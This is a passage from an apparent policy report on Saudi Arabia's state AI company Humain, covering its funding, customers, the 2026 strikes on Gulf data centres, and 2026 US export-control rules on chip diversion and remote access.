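So far the PIF has shared the cost mostly with other parts of the state. Aramco is a state company, and the economy minister chairs Infra. Aramco's cash, the Infra loans and the planned private fund total about $5.8 billion. At $22 million per megawatt, that would pay for about 260 MW, less than a tenth of the 3 GW target, though Humain could borrow against the money.

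### The war between the United States and Iran

In early March 2026, drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Hancock describes the attacks as the first to directly target and disrupt a major American technology company's data centres. AWS moved customers' work to other regions and warned of a "prolonged" recovery.

Humain told Bloomberg around the start of September that its timeline was still on track despite the war. The public dates are not enough to confirm or refute this. Work at Al-Saad began in the same month as the strikes, and the Oxagon partners later gave an earlier start date. The AMD venture slipped from 2026 to 2027, but AMD did not mention the war when discussing its schedule.

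The war may affect Humain's sales and borrowing more than its construction. A company renting 50 MW for several years has to consider whether the building will survive, and so does a lender. Hancock wrote that the geopolitical situation could make it hard to secure long-term customers. The agreements of August and October suggest that the war has not deterred all customers, but the largest agreements are not yet binding.

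### Who uses the capacity

Most customers already using Humain's chips are Saudi. Government bodies and companies run work on the Nvidia cloud, and Aramco plans to use Humain's services across its industrial operations, which would make one of Humain's owners a major customer. Humain and AMD also sell a package called "AI in a Box" for firms in oil and gas, finance and manufacturing that are starting to use AI.

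Adobe, the American software company, is the best-known foreign user. It is moving its regional data captioning to Humain's Qualcomm processors, and Humain called it the first global software company to make such a move. Captioning is a fairly modest task, and TelecomTV's report does not include its volume.

The larger foreign customers are still to come:

- Nebius, an AI cloud company based in the Netherlands, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW at Oxagon. Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* notes that this is half of the first 100 MW.
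- An unnamed American customer would take 50 MW of the Vera Rubin chips, as The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported on the same day as the Nebius deal. The target date is June 2027. Humain's own cloud would get the other 20 MW a month or two later.
- Together AI, a San Francisco company that rents out computing power and runs open-source models, plans a new 250 MW data centre with Humain for customers worldwide.
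- The French developer Mistral will "explore using" Humain's data centres, according to Mistral (2026).

Together AI expects its partnership to bring in more than $5 billion in annualised revenue in its first year. If all of that came from the 250 MW site, revenue would be about $20 million a year per megawatt, nearly as much as the $22 million per megawatt estimated above for the building and chips. Few investments earn back their cost that quickly, so either the forecast is very optimistic or it includes business beyond the new site.

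Saudi money also finances some of this demand. Aramco's venture arm led an $800 million funding round for Together AI in July 2026, Middle East AI News (2026) reported, shortly before Together AI agreed to the Saudi data centre. Humain intends to use the same method more widely and is preparing a venture fund of $10 billion or more. Amin said the fund would invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres for part of their computing or to employ people in the kingdom. Such customers are real, but they are weaker evidence that Saudi computing power can compete on price than a final contract with Nebius would be.

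### What Humain means by sovereign AI

Humain and its partners use the word "sovereign" in several senses. In their joint announcement, Humain and Mistral defined sovereign AI as AI that keeps data, computing and operations "under the customer's control". The customer can be a ministry in Riyadh or a bank in another country, so Humain can sell this kind of sovereignty as a service to anyone. It is separate from Saudi Arabia's control over its own technology.

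AMD, Cisco and Humain promise customers more control over where their data is stored. This is the easiest promise to keep, and it suits customers such as the government bodies on the Nvidia cloud. Alvarez & Marsal counts Saudi data-protection law among the main sources of demand. A ministry's files can stay in Riyadh even if the chips are American. But the war exposed a drawback of keeping data in the country. AWS could move work out of the damaged data centres to other regions, whereas a customer whose data must remain in Saudi Arabia can move it only to another Saudi site.

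ALLaM, an Arabic language model that Humain took over from the state's data authority, is the most clearly Saudi-made part of the programme. The version with 34 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, was reportedly trained on more than 500 billion Arabic tokens, or pieces of words. The public can use ALLaM through Humain Chat, a free app. Owning the model lets Humain adapt it to local dialects and rules without asking a foreign developer. Humain has still turned to Mistral for help with further models that work well in Arabic, in a collaboration worth hundreds of millions of euros.

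Humain plans to build more computing power than Arabic models need. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 10²³ operations for ALLaM's Arabic text. A cluster of 18,000 GB300s could do that in a few hours if each chip managed a quadrillion useful operations a second. Experiments, other languages and larger models would multiply the work, and answering millions of users takes computing power too, but a model like ALLaM would still not require gigawatts.

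**Computing power for export.** Sales abroad come much closer to explaining the plans. In November 2025, HUMAIN quoted Amin as saying that Saudi Arabia was becoming the "third pillar of global AI infrastructure". The foreign minister likewise endorsed clusters that would serve global demand, and Neom's chief executive, Aiman Al-Mudaifer, presented Oxagon's power, land and connections as attractions for AI companies. The customer list fits this aim, since foreign companies will take half of the first capacity at Oxagon and 50 of the 70 MW of Rubin chips if the October agreements become final.

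Exporting computing power could give Saudi Arabia income and some influence over the companies that rent it. It also makes the kingdom more dependent on American suppliers, because the Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm processors in Humain's data centres are American designs. At the October plan's average of 3.1 kilowatts per chip, 3 GW would power nearly a million Nvidia chips, but Washington's first approval covered 35,000.

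## The export rules of 2026 and the dispute over diversion and control

No public evidence shows that anyone has diverted AI chips from Saudi Arabia to China. Critics of the sales point to the kingdom's business ties with China, thin oversight in Washington and suspected smuggling elsewhere. In 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance and two rules relevant to these concerns. Humain's suppliers still need a licence to send it advanced chips, and since 19 November Humain has also had to know which of its customers have Chinese parent companies.

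### Smuggling, renting, theft and dependence

Someone could ship the chips themselves to China. American suspicions of this kind mostly concern countries other than Saudi Arabia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported allegations about $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, in which some of the chips may have ended up in China. The Commerce Department has also named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Saudi Arabia's absence from that list does not show that its risk is low, because the list extends the licence requirement to places that lacked one, and the kingdom has had one since 2023. The lack of a known Saudi case is also weak evidence of low risk, since Humain's first Nvidia shipment arrived only in December 2025 and the company's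 reports to BIS are not public.

Washington allows some chip sales to China. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau reviews applications to sell H200-class chips there case by case. Humain's GB300s are a generation newer, so a smuggler would have more to gain from them.

A Chinese company could also rent the chips over a network while they stayed in Riyadh. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So until November 2026, the general rules did not stop a Saudi data centre from renting restricted chips to a Chinese customer, although a licence condition could. Humain says it is not allowed to let anyone train Chinese frontier models on its chips, and it has named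 no Chinese customer.

Other Saudi companies work with Chinese cloud providers. Elizabeth Dent's *Saudi AI Ambitions Create a U.S. Opening* (The Washington Institute, 2026) lists several deals. The telecoms company Mobily agreed to build cloud infrastructure with ByteDance's BytePlus, and Tencent Cloud won a finance contract. The paper also groups an Arabic model built on a Chinese platform with other companies' deals, but the headline of the news report it cites attributes the model to Humain and the platform to the Chinese developer MiniMax. That deal is poor evidence that American technology is being diverted from the kingdom, because it involves Saudi Arabia importing Chinese technology.

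Another danger is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. American companies would expose their weights to theft by running their best models in Saudi data centres. No theft from a Saudi site has become public, but the presence of Chinese equipment and contractors nearby causes concern. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) reports that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have built up data centres and telecoms networks across four Gulf states, including Saudi Arabia. Dent warns in The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* (2026) that China could get in through a contractor, a cloud customer or connected hardware, even without the Gulf partner's knowledge.

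Export law does little about the theft of model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule created a control on exporting certain weights, but BIS never enforced it, and the November rule deleted it. Protection depends on each company's own security and on the unpublished conditions of Humain's export approval.

The last worry, which does not depend on China, is that a foreign government could gain power over American companies by hosting computing they cannot do without. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, warned that the United States, having freed itself from the region's oil, should not come to depend on the region for AI. Their article appeared days before Humain's launch and concerns the Gulf as a whole. Experts cited by The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, likewise feared that the world's biggest data centres would end up in the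 Middle East.

AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026) describes Silicon Valley companies looking at moving some of their computing abroad, with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates competing to host it. But little of Humain's planned capacity is running, so for now Humain depends on American companies far more than they depend on Humain. If American companies come to depend more on Humain, none of the 2026 measures will limit that dependence, because they do not cap how much of its computing an American company may place in the Gulf. The Diffusion Rule's 7 per cent ceiling would have done so.

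### The May guidance on Chinese-owned firms

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that sellers still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the firm operated. This requirement had applied since November 2023. The Diffusion Rule moved it, for the most powerful chips, into a different section of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing that rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too.

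The guidance mattered most in countries where other buyers needed no licence. Buyers in Saudi Arabia did need one, so it changed little for Humain. It did confirm that a Chinese company could not get round the controls by buying chips through a subsidiary in Riyadh. But the guidance covered who receives chips, and it did not stop a Chinese company from renting them from a Saudi owner.

### The Emirates' promotion in July

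On 10 July BIS moved the United Arab Emirates from groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, the most favoured group. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), changed no other country's entry. Saudi Arabia therefore remains outside A:5 and in D:4, which is enough to require a licence for advanced AI chips. Its older listing in D:3 does not affect those chips. Saudi Arabia is not in D:5, so Humain does not count as a company from an embargoed country.

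Even in the Emirates, A:5 membership does not free every buyer from licensing. As the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains, BIS approves buyers one by one. The resulting gap between the two countries is wide:

| Who receives the chips | In the Emirates | In Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | No licence | Licence |
| Leading local AI company | No licence for G42 and its Core42 business until 6 April 2027 | Licence for Humain |
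| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI | No licence | Licence |
| Other companies | Licence, unless BIS adds them to its list | Licence |

Several of the American companies in the table, including Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, are Humain's partners. Each can now send chips to its own data centre in Abu Dhabi without applying to Washington, but would have to apply to send them to one in Riyadh. That gives them a reason to build in the Emirates first.

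BIS justified the promotion by citing the Emirates' status as a Major Defense Partner, its role in the American campaign against Iran, its investments in the United States and its own system of export controls. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also stressed the country's growing part in American strategy towards Iran. BIS gives no reason in the rule for not promoting Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia was also absent in November, when the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) lists Israel, the Emirates and Qatar as the signatories from the region.

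Much of the recent commentary on Gulf chips is about the Emirates and applies only in part to Saudi Arabia. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) objected that it was unclear what the United States had received for relaxing its controls. That objection does not yet apply to Saudi Arabia, which has had no such relaxation, but it would if the kingdom joined A:5 on similar terms. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's CSET, traces Washington's support for a partnership between Microsoft and G42 to 2024, before Humain existed. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* says that partnership inspired the Diffusion Rule.

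CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* also reports that Emirati officials said they were "decoupling" from China in AI while trying to keep broader economic ties. That claim does not apply to Saudi Arabia. Humain has promised to avoid Huawei's equipment, but Saudi companies were signing Chinese cloud deals in the same week that Humain announced its American deals.

Humain may still hope to follow G42. Mohammed Soliman, by September a director at the consultancy McLarty Associates, told Hancock that bringing in outside investors helps Humain pay for construction and is also how it "gets ready for a G42-style arrangement with Washington". G42 has held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. The motive is clear from the July rule, under which G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their approval.

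Humain is a long way from meeting that standard. The Public Investment Fund and Aramco own all of it, and the private money it is seeking would go into a data-centre fund. A stock-market listing could bring in foreign shareholders, but Humain has set no date more specific than its aim of listing by 2029. A Saudi copy of the Emirati rule would not exempt Humain as part of the government either, because the exemption for agencies excludes state-owned corporations. Soliman's reading is plausible as an account of Humain's aims, but the Emirati terms would require the Saudi state to give up much more than it has offered so far.

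### What Humain and its suppliers must do since November

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it applies while the public can still comment on it. It closes the gap that the May guidance left. A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it knows that the site will provide a significant volume of computing power to firms with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Under American export law, a seller that is aware of a high probability of such use counts as knowing about it, so it cannot avoid the requirement by not asking.

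Nvidia and AMD already need a licence for any large sale to Saudi Arabia. Under the new requirement, they must also check Humain's customers, including any Chinese ownership or control. If Humain starts serving Chinese-owned customers above the limit after the chips arrive, it must get a licence for the change of use, even if it told the truth when it bought the chips.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million in total processing performance, the score BIS uses to measure computing power. About 760 of Nvidia's H100s would reach it. A GB300 scores several times as much, so 200 to 300 of them would be enough, and they would draw less than a megawatt. Humain could not avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing over several sites, because computing power in linked data centres is counted together.

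If each chip manages a quadrillion useful operations a second, a customer just under the limit, with 250 GB300s, could repeat the training of Humain's ALLaM model on Arabic text in about five days. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, which the largest recent models have exceeded, would take the same chips almost 13 years. The rule therefore allows small Chinese projects in Riyadh without a licence, but not enough computing power to train a frontier model.

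The rule is wider than the restriction Amin has described because it covers inference as well as training. A large Chinese company would need BIS's approval to rent thousands of Humain's chips even if it used them only to answer its users. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop. It is narrower than Amin's restriction in another respect, because it depends on who the customer is, not where a model was developed. A Saudi ministry can still run a Chinese open-source model on Humain's chips.

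Indirect access will probably be the hardest part for Humain. Two of its largest prospective customers, Nebius and Together AI, rent computing power to other companies. Humain can easily establish that neither is Chinese, but it must also find out whether their customers are, and how much capacity those customers use. It will need contracts that require both companies to disclose this information.

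Data centres that were already serving Chinese-owned firms above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Nothing public suggests that Humain is among them. BIS will judge applications case by case, with no stated presumption either way, so Humain cannot tell a Chinese customer in advance whether Washington would agree. BIS could also add a company involved in evasion to the Entity List, which would restrict its purchases from American suppliers. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, tighter licensing or a worse place in the export control system, so the Saudi government has its own reasons to watch what Humain does.

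### The case for the sales

In his January memo for the Middle East Institute, Soliman makes the commercial and strategic case for selling. He sees the contest with China as a "compute marathon", in which the country with more computing power gets better AI, and argues that the United States needs foreign partners to stay ahead. Gulf data centres would let American AI developers and cloud companies serve Asia and Africa from sites that Washington has approved.

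Senate Democrats replied in 2025 that the Gulf deals would take scarce chips away from American developers and slow construction at home, as CEPA reported. The 35,000 chips approved for Humain must have only a small effect on American supply, but the 600,000 it wants could have a noticeable one. Many of those chips might still serve American customers, since American companies have reserved or discussed much of Humain's planned capacity. But using Humain's chips would also make American developers more dependent on a Saudi state company.

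Supporters of the sales also say that if American companies stay away, Huawei will take their place. The argument holds for Humain, which gave up Huawei's equipment to get Nvidia's, but it is weaker for the kingdom as a whole. Humain's purchase of GB300s gives a Saudi bank that uses Tencent's cloud no need to change supplier, for example. The Week points out that existing Chinese infrastructure keeps running, and that cheap Chinese open-source models give Gulf states an alternative that chip sales may not counter.

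Dent argues in her September analysis that the main attraction is influence. She notes that most of Humain's partners are American and recommends a clear, phased path to more advanced technology, with each step tied to safeguards and to the wider relationship. A one-off approval would give Washington much less to bargain with, because it cannot easily take back chips already in Saudi Arabia.

Washington's leverage will therefore fall as Humain installs more chips, but it will not disappear. Known approvals cover only a small part of the Nvidia chips that Humain plans to deploy, and the company will need newer generations to stay competitive. The November rule also gives BIS legal authority over how Humain uses chips after delivery. Washington's leverage would be weakest if Humain had completed most of its planned building and could wait several years before buying more chips.

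### The case against

The critics' main concern is Saudi Arabia's ties to China. Dent supports more cooperation but argued in November that Saudi officials must show they can protect their data centres, which is harder while the kingdom works with both American and Chinese companies. The ties she describes are well documented and give China more opportunities, but they do not establish that Humain has misused any chips. Humain could answer much of the criticism by letting outsiders inspect its controls.

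Outsiders do not currently know what those controls must include. Soliman, although he favours the sales, called on the Commerce Department to publish the "rigorous security and reporting requirements" it set for Humain and G42. He wants common standards for site security, cybersecurity and preventing leaks to restricted countries, mainly so that chipmakers and data-centre operators can invest with confidence. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, similarly suggests requiring Gulf companies to follow American cybersecurity standards and report on their measures, but for security reasons.

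The department could fairly keep details such as the layout of a site's defences secret, but that does not justify withholding the general terms. Even the July rule, which names approved companies in the Emirates and gives the date G42's approval expires, does not list the security measures G42 must take.

Someone would still have to enforce published conditions. The American Security Project notes that BIS lost staff and $20 million of its budget in 2025, after a 2022 estimate that it needed $25 million more. It also points to a possible conflict of interest in reported business deals between Gulf leaders and the Trump family. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), however, its chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the November rule as a serious effort to close gaps that China had used for years.

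The rule makes enforcement easier in one respect, because BIS no longer has to prove that a chip left the building, but it also gives the bureau more to check. BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although BIS has to apply it. To verify a report from Riyadh, its officials would have to compare Humain's customer records with the actual use of thousands of chips, then trace the owners of companies that rent through Nebius or Together AI.
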